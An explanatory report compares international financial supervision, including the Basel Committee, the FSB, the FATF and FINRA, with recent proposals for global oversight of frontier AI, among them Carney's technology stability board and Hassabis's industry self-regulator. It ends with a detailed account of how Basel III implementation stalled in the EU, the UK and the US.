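# Global supervision of AI on the model of financial supervision, with the G7 and G20 as possible sponsors

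## How banks and markets are supervised across borders

Banks, insurers and securities markets operate across borders, but national authorities supervise them. Since the 1970s those authorities have built international bodies, several of them based in Basel, Switzerland, through which they agree on common rules, exchange information and check one another's work. These bodies have little formal power. In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who once chaired one of them, the Financial Stability Board, called for something similar for artificial intelligence.

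### Regulation, supervision and coordination

Specialists use "regulation" to mean the writing of rules, which is narrower than the everyday sense of almost anything a government does to a bank. One such rule requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is roughly the money of the bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

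Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular firms by an authority that can demand information and order changes. The Federal Reserve keeps dedicated teams of full-time examiners at the largest American banks, according to its *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities*. The examiners study a bank's operations and how well it manages its risks, and they require corrective action if it manages them badly, but they do not run the bank. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* compares them to referees and explains that they are needed because "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk". Unlike referees, though, examiners may object to a bank that has broken no rules, for instance because it has lent too much to a single industry.

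The standard early example of coordination between supervisors in different countries is the Concordat of 1975, a short set of principles issued by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors. It divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures between the home supervisor, in the country where the bank is based, and the host supervisor, in a country where it does business. The Concordat relied on existing supervisors and created no new inspectors. According to the Committee, one aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision.

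### No world supervisor

National authorities hold legal power over banks, though in the European Union regional authorities hold part of it. Several authorities often share this power, as in the United States, where three federal agencies and the states' banking departments supervise banks.

Nothing comparable exists at world level. Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, and its members commit to writing its standards into their domestic rules. Responsibility for financial rules "remains where it belongs: with domestic policymakers", according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Timeline*. Lawyers call such commitments soft law, meaning that they are not legally binding but governments expect one another to carry them out.

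The Basel Committee has a very weak legal basis. The chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that the Committee is not legally an international organisation and that its charter is not a treaty. Yet the same chapter reports that countries widely adopt the Committee's standards, including countries with no seat on it. The 8% capital rule began as an agreement among about a dozen rich countries and eventually came into force in virtually every country with internationally active banks.

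### Where the bodies came from

Many countries introduced or strengthened bank supervision after the Great Depression of the 1930s, but for about forty years they cooperated very little across borders. That changed after 1974, when German regulators closed Herstatt, a medium-sized bank, after it had received Deutsche marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York.

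On 26 June 1974 the German supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange trading. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank, and Norman (2015) writes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* that its failure should have been a local matter. But the order came after banks in Germany had closed for the day, while New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Deutschmarks to Herstatt and never received the dollars they were due in return. Banks from New York to Singapore lost about $620 million, according to American Banker (2011).

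Payments then began to stall as New York banks waited to see money coming in before sending their own. On two or three consecutive days, clearing ran until one in the morning. From 1 July the New York clearing house let banks recall a payment the morning after they had sent it, so nobody abroad could treat a dollar payment as final until the next business day. London's bankers protested. At Schroders, a London merchant bank, raising six-month deposits had taken five minutes and now took about half a day.

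In December 1974, after the American bank Franklin National had also failed, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee. Goodhart, an economist who wrote a history of the Committee, argues that the governors were concerned mainly with the currency turmoil, and much less with how home and host supervisors should divide their work. The Committee's first well-known product, the Concordat, nevertheless dealt with that division. The technical flaw that Herstatt had exposed, the gap between paying one currency and receiving the other, took much longer to address, and Norman describes three decades of work on it.

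In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering, a threat that had built up gradually. The United Nations had estimated the proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion in 1987. Some countries had laws that let the authorities pursue money laundering but many did not, so authorities lost sight of the money as soon as it crossed a border, according to *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's history of its first thirty years. The task force started with 16 members. Within a year it had agreed 40 Recommendations on how to detect, prevent and punish laundering, and in 1991 it began to monitor whether its members followed them. Its remit later grew to cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but it ran on temporary mandates until 2019.

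By the late 1990s, banking, securities and insurance each had an international group of supervisors. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, what international supervision lacked. Tietmeyer replied in *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision* (1999) that each group watched part of the system, but none had the information or capacity to assess how risks were developing across all of it. He also pointed to unsupervised firms, such as heavily indebted investment funds, whose troubles could spread to the banks that dealt with them.

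Tietmeyer proposed the Financial Stability Forum, a regular meeting of finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and the existing international bodies, with a small secretariat in Basel. He did not ask for a new authority, writing that "sweeping institutional changes are not needed". The G7 agreed at once, and the Forum first met in April 1999, about six months after the G7 had commissioned his report. It began with working groups on hedge funds, offshore financial centres and short-term capital flows (Tietmeyer, 1999, *Evolving Cooperation and Coordination in Financial Market Surveillance*).

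More than thirty years of coordinated supervision did not prevent the crash of 2007–09 and left the financial system badly exposed to it. According to the Basel Committee, banks entered the crash with too much debt and too few liquid assets. At the worst point, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported under the Committee's rules. Anyone proposing to copy this model should keep that record in mind. Governments responded by expanding the system. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, which includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, called for the Financial Stability Forum to widen its membership, and in April 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) replaced the Forum, according to the FSB's *History of the FSB*.

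Governments founded these bodies quickly once something had gone wrong. The Basel Committee came less than six months after Herstatt, and the FSB seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Agreeing on standards sometimes took far longer. The Basel Committee issued its first capital standard in 1988, more than 13 years after it was founded, and by then a debt crisis in Latin America had alarmed supervisors again. The FATF had its 40 Recommendations ready within a year, so agreement need not take that long.

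### Who does what

National authorities have the legal powers and do the supervising. International bodies called standard setters sit loosely above them and write common rules, which their members then put into their own law. The Basel Committee writes the rules for banks, IOSCO (the International Organization of Securities Commissions) for markets in shares, bonds and other securities, and IAIS (the International Association of Insurance Supervisors) for insurance. The FATF's rules apply to all three sectors, because criminals can launder money through any of them.

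The FSB brings national authorities and standard setters together and looks for weaknesses in the system as a whole, which Tietmeyer had found nobody was doing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in trouble, and the World Bank supports developing countries. Since 1999 they have run a joint programme that examines entire financial sectors, one country at a time. The assessment is mandatory for countries whose financial sectors could spread trouble abroad and voluntary for the rest, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*.

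The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is the oldest of the group. Governments set it up in 1930 to manage Germany's reparation payments after the First World War. That task ended within about two years, but the BIS survived as a meeting place and bank for central banks. Although it does not supervise anyone, it supplies secretariats, statistics and a building, which helps explain how new committees could start work so fast.

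| Body | Members | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements | 63 central banks | Hosts and supports the Basel-based bodies; acts as a bank for central banks |
| Basel Committee | 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Minimum standards for banks |
| IOSCO | Over 200 members from 130 jurisdictions, covering 95% of the world's securities markets | Standards for securities markets |
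| IAIS | Insurance supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions, covering 97% of the world's premiums | Standards for insurance |
| FATF | 36 countries and two regional organisations (2019) | Standards against money laundering and terrorist financing; identifies countries that fall short |
| Financial Stability Board | National authorities, standard setters and international financial institutions | Coordination; watching for risks to the whole system |
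| IMF and World Bank | Nearly all countries | Assessments of countries' financial sectors |

"Jurisdiction" is the usual word in this field because some members, such as Hong Kong, have their own financial law but are not countries. No body in the table can fine or close a bank.

### Frontier AI and the institutes that test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Financial authorities have begun to worry about these models. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned of the models' growing autonomy and problem-solving ability, named cyber risk as the most immediate concern, and called on authorities to support safe release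 and deployment. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". But the FSB's mandate is financial stability. Its members can press banks to prepare for attacks that use AI, but this does not give them general authority over the companies that make the models.

The nearest thing AI has to an international group of supervisors is a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The network was formed in November 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation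 and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It mostly develops shared methods for measuring what models can do.

Most of the institutes cannot order a company to do anything, so they are testers more than supervisors. They have also promised one another little. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the American member would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. The Basel Committee's charter, by contrast, commits its members to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests", though they no doubt look after their own banks too.

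National financial supervisors had legal powers decades before they began to coordinate across borders. For AI, governments already have an international network, but most of its members lack supervisory powers to coordinate. It is therefore unclear which parts of financial supervision governments could copy for AI, which parts would first require new national powers, and which forum of governments could sponsor the result by giving it a mandate, its first members and deadlines.

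## Proposals for a global AI body on the financial model

Several people have proposed overseeing AI through a body modeled on a financial one, but their proposals differ considerably because they chose different models. Most want a coordinating board like the Financial Stability Board (FSB). One proposal is for a standard setter like the Basel Committee that might also check whether countries follow its standards, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does. Another is for an industry self-regulator that would police companies directly, funded by their fees and overseen by a government agency.

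Carney wants a coordinating board, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American self-regulator. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan much like Hassabis's. The choice matters most when a company is about to release a model that may be dangerous, because a self-regulator might have some power over the company, whereas a coordinating board has none.

### Carney's technology stability board

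Carney proposed a technology stability board in an interview with Bloomberg News on 14 September 2026. He saw "a need for coordination" and thought a board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense" (Platt and Dobby, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*). He also expected it to bring "greater value creation". Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, so he presumably knows that it has little formal power.

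Three months earlier, Carney had drawn a different parallel with finance. In June 2026, a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. While visiting Ireland a few days before a G7 summit, Carney told reporters that this was "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models" and compared it with the links between banks that the 2008 crisis had exposed, according to *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026). He did not blame any particular company.

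Before 2008, banks had lent heavily to one another and bought similar assets, so trouble at one quickly reached the rest. Carney argued that organisations running on the same few AI models also share a weakness, even if each chose its model sensibly. A coordinating board suits this problem fairly well, because a single company or government cannot easily see how many banks, hospitals and ministries depend on a given model, just as no group of supervisors in the 1990s could see the whole financial system. The parallel is weaker for how trouble spreads. A failed bank leaves debts it cannot pay, whereas a customer who loses one AI model can often switch to another, at some cost.

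The June shutdown also came from a government rather than from a failure of the models, so a body that only checked whether AI companies were behaving safely would not have prevented it. Canada therefore worries about access to AI as well as safety. At a Toronto event that Platt and Dobby also covered, Dave McKay, the chief executive of Royal Bank of Canada, said that companies were releasing the most powerful tools only selectively outside the United States, and that a country needs those tools to defend itself against cyberattacks. A technology stability board could face conflicting demands as a result, with some members wanting a model held back and others wanting it sooner.

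At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, Carney gave a longer list of dangers than before, citing risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. He called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). He also suggested that countries start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents, according to press reports summarised in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). These are modest steps that would not require companies to change anything.

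Much of the design is still undecided. Carney met China's president, Xi Jinping, the day before his remarks in Shenzhen, and the Canadian government's summary of the meeting promised closer cooperation on global AI governance. But EconoTimes notes that the summary named no coordinating body or timetable. Carney has also not settled who would belong to the board. The FSB includes both the United States and China, so a board with the same membership would too, whereas the existing network of AI safety institutes does not include China.

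It is also unclear whom each country would send to the board. Without supervisors who can demand confidential information, a board made up of AI ministries and safety institutes would have to rely largely on what companies chose to tell its members. The FSB also had the Basel Committee and other standard setters to coordinate from its first day, but Carney has not explained who would write the standards for a technology stability board.

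Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called urgently for a global AI board but given few specifics. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference on 3 December 2026 that Canada wanted something set up very quickly. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) describes both him and Carney as promoting the board internationally. When a reporter asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to what Canada was doing by itself, citing domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and $150 million for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

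The same article describes Carney's idea as a board "to regulate AI", which overstates what Carney proposed. The FSB does not regulate banks, and a board modelled on it would not regulate AI companies.

### Earlier proposals

The name "technology stability board" has a close Canadian precedent in the Digital Stability Board, which Robert Fay proposed in a 2019 essay, *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework*. Fay worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, and had earlier been an aide to Carney at the Bank of Canada. His plan mainly concerned social media and other online platforms but also covered AI. The board would coordinate work on common standards, watch for vulnerabilities and advise governments on good practice. It would start with whichever countries were willing to join. Unlike the FSB, it would include civil society groups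 alongside officials.

In 2020 Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed something similar, a G20 coordinating committee for the governance of AI, in a policy brief written for Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency. By then governments, companies and professional associations had published dozens of sets of AI principles, and the G20 had endorsed its own in 2019. The three thought that someone needed to connect these efforts and find the gaps between them. Tietmeyer had said much the same of financial supervisors in 1999, but those supervisors already had legal powers, while an AI committee in 2020 would have had little to connect except statements of principle.

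Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman were more worried about crises. Bremmer is a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division. Their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The AI Power Paradox*, argued that AI needed several institutions because no single one could do everything. It proposed a scientific panel to establish the facts, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and an arrangement between the major powers to prevent an AI arms race. It also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on how financial authorities try to contain a crisis before it spreads. National regulators would pool their expertise in the board and respond together when something went wrong.

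Bremmer and Suleyman would also have this board deal directly with technology companies. They argue that the companies control much of what governments need to understand, though Suleyman was himself running an AI company when he wrote the essay. The argument has some merit, since in a crisis over an AI model, the developer's engineers may well be the only people who know how to fix it. But no commercial bank is a member of the FSB, and including companies in the discussions gives them influence over how officials define the problem.

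Also in 2023, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues compared four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The closest to the financial model was an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international safety standards, help governments adopt them and possibly monitor whether they did. Ho and colleagues drew on precedents including the FATF and the UN agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy. Some of the same researchers developed the monitoring role into a separate plan for certifying whole jurisdictions.

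Ho and colleagues acknowledged that experts did not yet agree on what a good safety standard for an advanced model would contain, that the technology might move faster than governments could negotiate, and that a country that expected to gain from ignoring the standards would need some reason to join. A coordinating board largely avoids these problems, since its members can talk before they agree on anything. This probably explains some of its appeal to politicians, though a board that only talked would leave them unsolved.

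No forum of governments has created any of these bodies, perhaps partly because of timing. The Basel Committee and the FSB each followed a frightening bank failure, and nothing comparable had happened with AI in 2019, 2020 or 2023. If timing mattered, Carney's proposal might do better mostly for reasons other than its design, since he made it after the June shutdown, when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.

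### Hassabis's plan for an American self-regulator

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis published a plan for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across almost all mental work, was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world was not ready for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that AI companies would fund the body and that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

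His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public must generally join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets exams for brokers and sends examiners into firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a member. Members fund it through fees.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go on to a federal court. The system dates from a 1938 law in which Congress let brokers police themselves under SEC supervision. It appeals to governments because they get a large staff of specialists without having to hire or pay them.

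Hassabis would apply this to AI in stages. A company would submit a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, a company would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. This second stage matters because, under a voluntary scheme, the company with the most worrying model would also have the strongest reason to stay away.

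The details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. They add that, three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to develop. The plan's prospects have since become harder to judge. Platt and Dobby noted that President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails in mid-September.

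#### Why the model is domestic

All of FINRA's authority comes from American law and the value of American customers. A foreign broker has to deal with it only to do business in the United States. A similar body for AI could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United States. Because many of the strongest models come from American companies, any release it delayed there would probably be delayed elsewhere too. Countries such as Canada and Japan would be affected by its decisions but have no say in them.

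It would have less power over foreign developers, especially those that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work). Anyone can download and run such a model, and the developer may have no American business to lose.

FINRA itself has had trouble overseeing sales of offshore products. The financier Allen Stanford used a Texas brokerage to sell certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua, in a fraud that reached about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009. FINRA oversaw the brokerage, and a committee of its board found later that year that staff had received warnings for years but held back, partly because they doubted that American securities law covered certificates from an offshore bank. An American AI body could have similar doubts about whether the law covered a model that a company trained in one country, hosted in another and sold in a third.

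Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise the question of legitimacy, since they expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding decide international standards. They also warn that tests of frontier models will produce findings that matter to national security, which FINRA's examinations never have, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Secrecy could be a problem for Carney's proposal too. If the American government classified the most important test results, its representatives on an international board might not be allowed to share them.

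#### Industry capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Bond issuers paid those agencies to rate their bonds, and public trust in the agencies fell sharply in the crisis. FINRA guards against capture by requiring that public members outnumber industry representatives on its board. Critics still worry about what Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call "composition drift", in which public members acquire interests of their own and the board gradually loses its focus on the public.

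Whether industry funds a supervisor probably matters less than whether companies can withhold the money, choose the staff or decide what the staff may see. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal agency that supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees on those banks, yet it is a government body with legal powers. AI is in a worse position than broking on the last point. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that outside testers currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. In addition, most people who know how to test frontier models work in the private sector.

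The proposed remedy is to split up the work. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds AI benchmarks. Model evaluation would be separate from both. This would make capture harder, although whoever wrote the definitions would still need advice from people who understand the models, most of whom have employers with a stake in how the terms are defined.

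Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, fears instead that the big companies will use safety to shut out competitors. In September 2026 he criticized a request by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for temporary waivers of antitrust law so that rival companies could discuss safety. Gomez said those laws exist to prevent cartels and the request should "raise a huge red flag" about the incentives behind it, Platt and Dobby reported. Gomez has an interest here too, since Cohere competes with larger companies that would probably have more influence in any self-regulator. He did not deny the risks, and wanted advance testing by an independent third party that no single country or company dominated. This goes further than Carney's proposal, because it would require someone to run the tests and companies to hand over their models.

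Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all published plans within five weeks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three want independent testing before release and a single, US-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei would go further than Hassabis and wants more direct government control. He proposes an agency that could block a release outright, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. His proposal is the closest of these to bank supervision, because a public authority would hold the power.

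### The proposals by function

| Proposal | Main function | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|
| Fay: Digital Stability Board (2019) | Coordinating board | None |
| Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi: G20 coordinating committee (2020) | Coordinating board | None |
| Bremmer and Suleyman: Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | Coordinating board, mainly for crises | None of its own; works with national regulators |
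| Ho and colleagues: Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | Standard setter, possibly also a checker of countries | Indirect, through governments |
| Hassabis: US standards body (2026) | Industry self-regulator | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US deployment |
| Amodei: federal agency (2026) | National regulator | Can block a release |
| Carney: technology stability board (2026) | Coordinating board | None specified |

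The proposed international bodies would have little or no direct power over companies, and the two proposed bodies with real power are American. Finance follows the same pattern, with national regulators holding the direct power over firms. So Carney's board and the kind of national regulator Amodei wants are not really rivals, because a technology stability board would be more useful if its members could give orders to companies in their own countries.

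### One dangerous release

Suppose an American company plans to release a new model in three weeks. It has let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model, and the institute finds the model can break into software that many banks use. Suppose also that a technology stability board exists but can only coordinate.

The board could still pass the warning to other governments within hours if its members had agreed in advance on how to handle secrets, and those governments could tell their banks to fix the software. A second institute could repeat the test, so that governments spent less time arguing about whether the finding was right. Members could jointly ask the company to wait, and it might well agree, to avoid a reputation for ignoring such requests. Afterwards, the board could collect what everyone had learned and recommend a common test for future models, which is close to what Carney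 suggested in Shenzhen.

But the board could not have made the company submit the model. If the company had refused, the institute would have found nothing for the board to pass on. The board also could not delay the release, impose a fine or take the model off the market. It would have no way to settle a disagreement among members about the danger, and a body that decides by consensus might not even agree on a joint request.

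A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after release, as Anthropic did in June. If the company has published the weights, people will have copied them within hours, and no authority can get all the copies back. Even a board that is good at sharing lessons from incidents would then be too late for that model, although it might help with the next one.

A coordinating board would have been better suited to the June shutdown. The United States acted under its own law, and users abroad lost models they relied on, much as banks abroad lost money when the German supervisor closed Herstatt. Governments can reduce that kind of harm without a world authority by agreeing to warn one another and to consider the timing of their actions. When a company releases a dangerous model, the more likely problem is that the home government does nothing. The other members could then warn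 their own banks and hospitals and, if their laws allowed it, keep the model out of their own markets, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

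## How governments take part while keeping legal authority

A government that joins the Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives up no legal power. It sends officials to meetings where they agree on a standard or a recommendation, and it then decides whether and how to put that into law. This last step can take most of a decade, as it has with the final part of Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

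### Who sits on the board

The Financial Stability Board's charter (2012) opens membership to national authorities responsible for financial stability, to international institutions such as the IMF, and to standard setters such as the Basel Committee. The membership list, last amended in 2020, has 24 countries and territories plus the European Union. Most send more than one authority. Canada sends its finance department, its central bank and its bank supervisor. The United States sends the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Singapore sends only its Monetary Authority, which is both central bank and supervisor. The number of seats a country gets depends on the size of its economy, the activity of its financial markets and how it divides responsibility for financial stability.

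The mix is useful because these authorities have different powers. A finance ministry can propose new laws but usually does not examine banks, while a supervisor can quickly order a bank to change course but must work within existing law. Together, they can cover most of what a country might want to promise. The charter also sets a minimum rank for representatives. Central banks send the governor or an immediate deputy, supervisors send their head or the head's deputy, and finance ministries send a deputy minister or deputy head. People at that level can usually speak for their institutions without checking first.

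The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, picked 12 international standards to promote around the world, but the countries that were supposed to improve their practices had no seat on it. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) calls this a "basic legitimacy problem" and finds that it weakened those countries' commitment. The FSB admitted the large emerging economies in 2009 and now meets non-members through six regional groups.

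### What members promise

The FSB makes all its decisions by consensus in a plenary of its members' representatives. A government that strongly objects can therefore usually stop a decision.

Under Article 6 of the charter, member jurisdictions commit to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, and implement international financial standards. They also agree to undergo periodic peer reviews and to take part in monitoring of whether they have kept their commitments. The commitment to implement standards is the most demanding because it covers rules that the standard setters have not yet written.

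Under Article 23, the charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so a member that ignores a standard has broken a promise but no law, and nobody can take it to court.

In January 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) became an association under Swiss law. Its articles of association (Financial Stability Board, 2013), which Mark Carney signed as chair, contain even stronger protections for governments. No decision can change a member's own law, and members can sit out any activity that conflicts with their law or policy. They can also leave at any time. Members owe no subscription because the Bank for International Settlements and voluntary contributions fund the FSB.

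### Why governments accept soft law

In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and most other democracies also involve their parliaments. Changing a treaty usually means repeating the process. Treaties would therefore be poorly suited to bank capital rules, which are long and technical and often turn out to contain mistakes. For example, the Basel Committee adopted new rules on trading losses in January 2016. By December 2017 its overseers had asked it to review them because of technical problems. It published a corrected version in January 2019, when governments might still have been ratifying the first version if it had been a treaty.

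Soft law also lets governments agree to more than they would in a treaty. A finance minister who signs a treaty on bank capital needs to be fairly confident that later parliaments will go along with it, while a central bank governor who endorses a Basel standard needs only to intend to carry it out and can raise difficulties later. Governments would probably refuse many of the same standards if a foreign court could enforce them.

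Governments could ignore the Basel Committee's standards, which are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. The standards' practical effect depends on what David Zaring, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls "reciprocal national implementation" (Zaring 2026). Each country adopts the rules partly because it expects its competitors to do the same. Banks that operate abroad then face similar requirements, and supervisors have more reason to trust a foreign bank.

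The same reasoning can work in reverse. If one large country stalls, the others have a reason to stall as well.

### The final Basel III package, 2017 to 2026

On 7 December 2017 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee endorsed the last part of Basel III, which, among other changes, limited how far banks could reduce their required capital by using their own risk models. The rules were due to start on 1 January 2022, with a five-year phase-in, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). The overseers reaffirmed that they expected "full, timely and consistent implementation". They also postponed the start of the market-risk rules, which cover losses from trading shares, bonds and derivatives, from 2019 to 2022.

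In March 2020 the overseers postponed the package by a year, to 1 January 2023, so that banks and supervisors could deal with Covid-19. They reaffirmed, this time unanimously, that they expected full and timely implementation (BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020)). When the new date arrived, the package was not a binding capital requirement in the EU, the UK or the US.

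#### The European Union

In the EU the rules needed legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed a regulation that entered into force in July 2024. It applied from 1 January 2025, except for the market-risk rules. The regulation allowed the European Commission to postpone those rules by up to two years and soften them for up to three if other countries departed significantly from the Basel standard.

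The European Commission has used all the leeway it had. It postponed the rules to 2026 and then to 2027, and on 4 June 2026 it adopted three years of relief, lasting until the end of 2029. The explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that, as of June 2024, the United States had neither implemented the rules nor been clear about when it would, and that its new plan of March 2026 still had no start date.

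The relief includes a multiplier, calculated for each bank and updated every three months, to offset any rise in required capital that the bank would otherwise face. The market-risk rules will therefore formally apply in the EU from January 2027, but they will have little effect until 2030 on many of the banks they were supposed to affect. Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which they could extend by another three (European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*).

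#### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the EU's bank capital law when it left the EU. To change that law, the Treasury revokes the old provisions and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, writes rules to replace them. In September 2024 the PRA delayed the start of the new rules by six months, to January 2026, partly because of other countries' timing. Four months later it delayed them again, to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about the United States.

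The final British rules came out on 20 January 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) keeps the 2027 start but delays the use of banks' own models for market risk until 2028. The supervisor could not make that delay alone because it required a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI the Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

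#### The United States

The American agencies had the simplest legal task. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators can write capital rules under powers Congress gave them long ago, if they first publish a proposal and take comments.

Their first proposal, in July 2023, would have raised capital requirements by 16%. Zaring compares this with 3% for British banks and 10% for European ones. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, noted that it "exceeds what is required by the Basel agreement". The proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed it, as Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) recounts. A milder 2024 version, which would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9% according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*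 (2026), did not become law either.

In March 2026 the agencies tried again, with three proposals that would modestly lower the total capital in the banking system (Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026)). The estimated reduction was $20 to $21 billion. The Federal Reserve's governors approved the proposals six to one. Michael Barr, who dissented, called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise" (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

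The rules were still not final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

| | Who makes the law | Start of the main rules | Start of the market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel agreement | Nobody; members promise to | 2022, later 2023 | 2019, later 2022, then 2023 |
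| European Union | Parliament and Council, with adjustments by the Commission | January 2025 | January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Treasury and PRA | January 2027 | January 2027; banks' own models in 2028 |
| United States | Three federal agencies | Not final | Not final |

### What the delays reveal

Governments keep their legal authority. The Basel Committee's overseers said twice that they expected timely implementation, but the dates passed, and no one could do more than monitor and complain.

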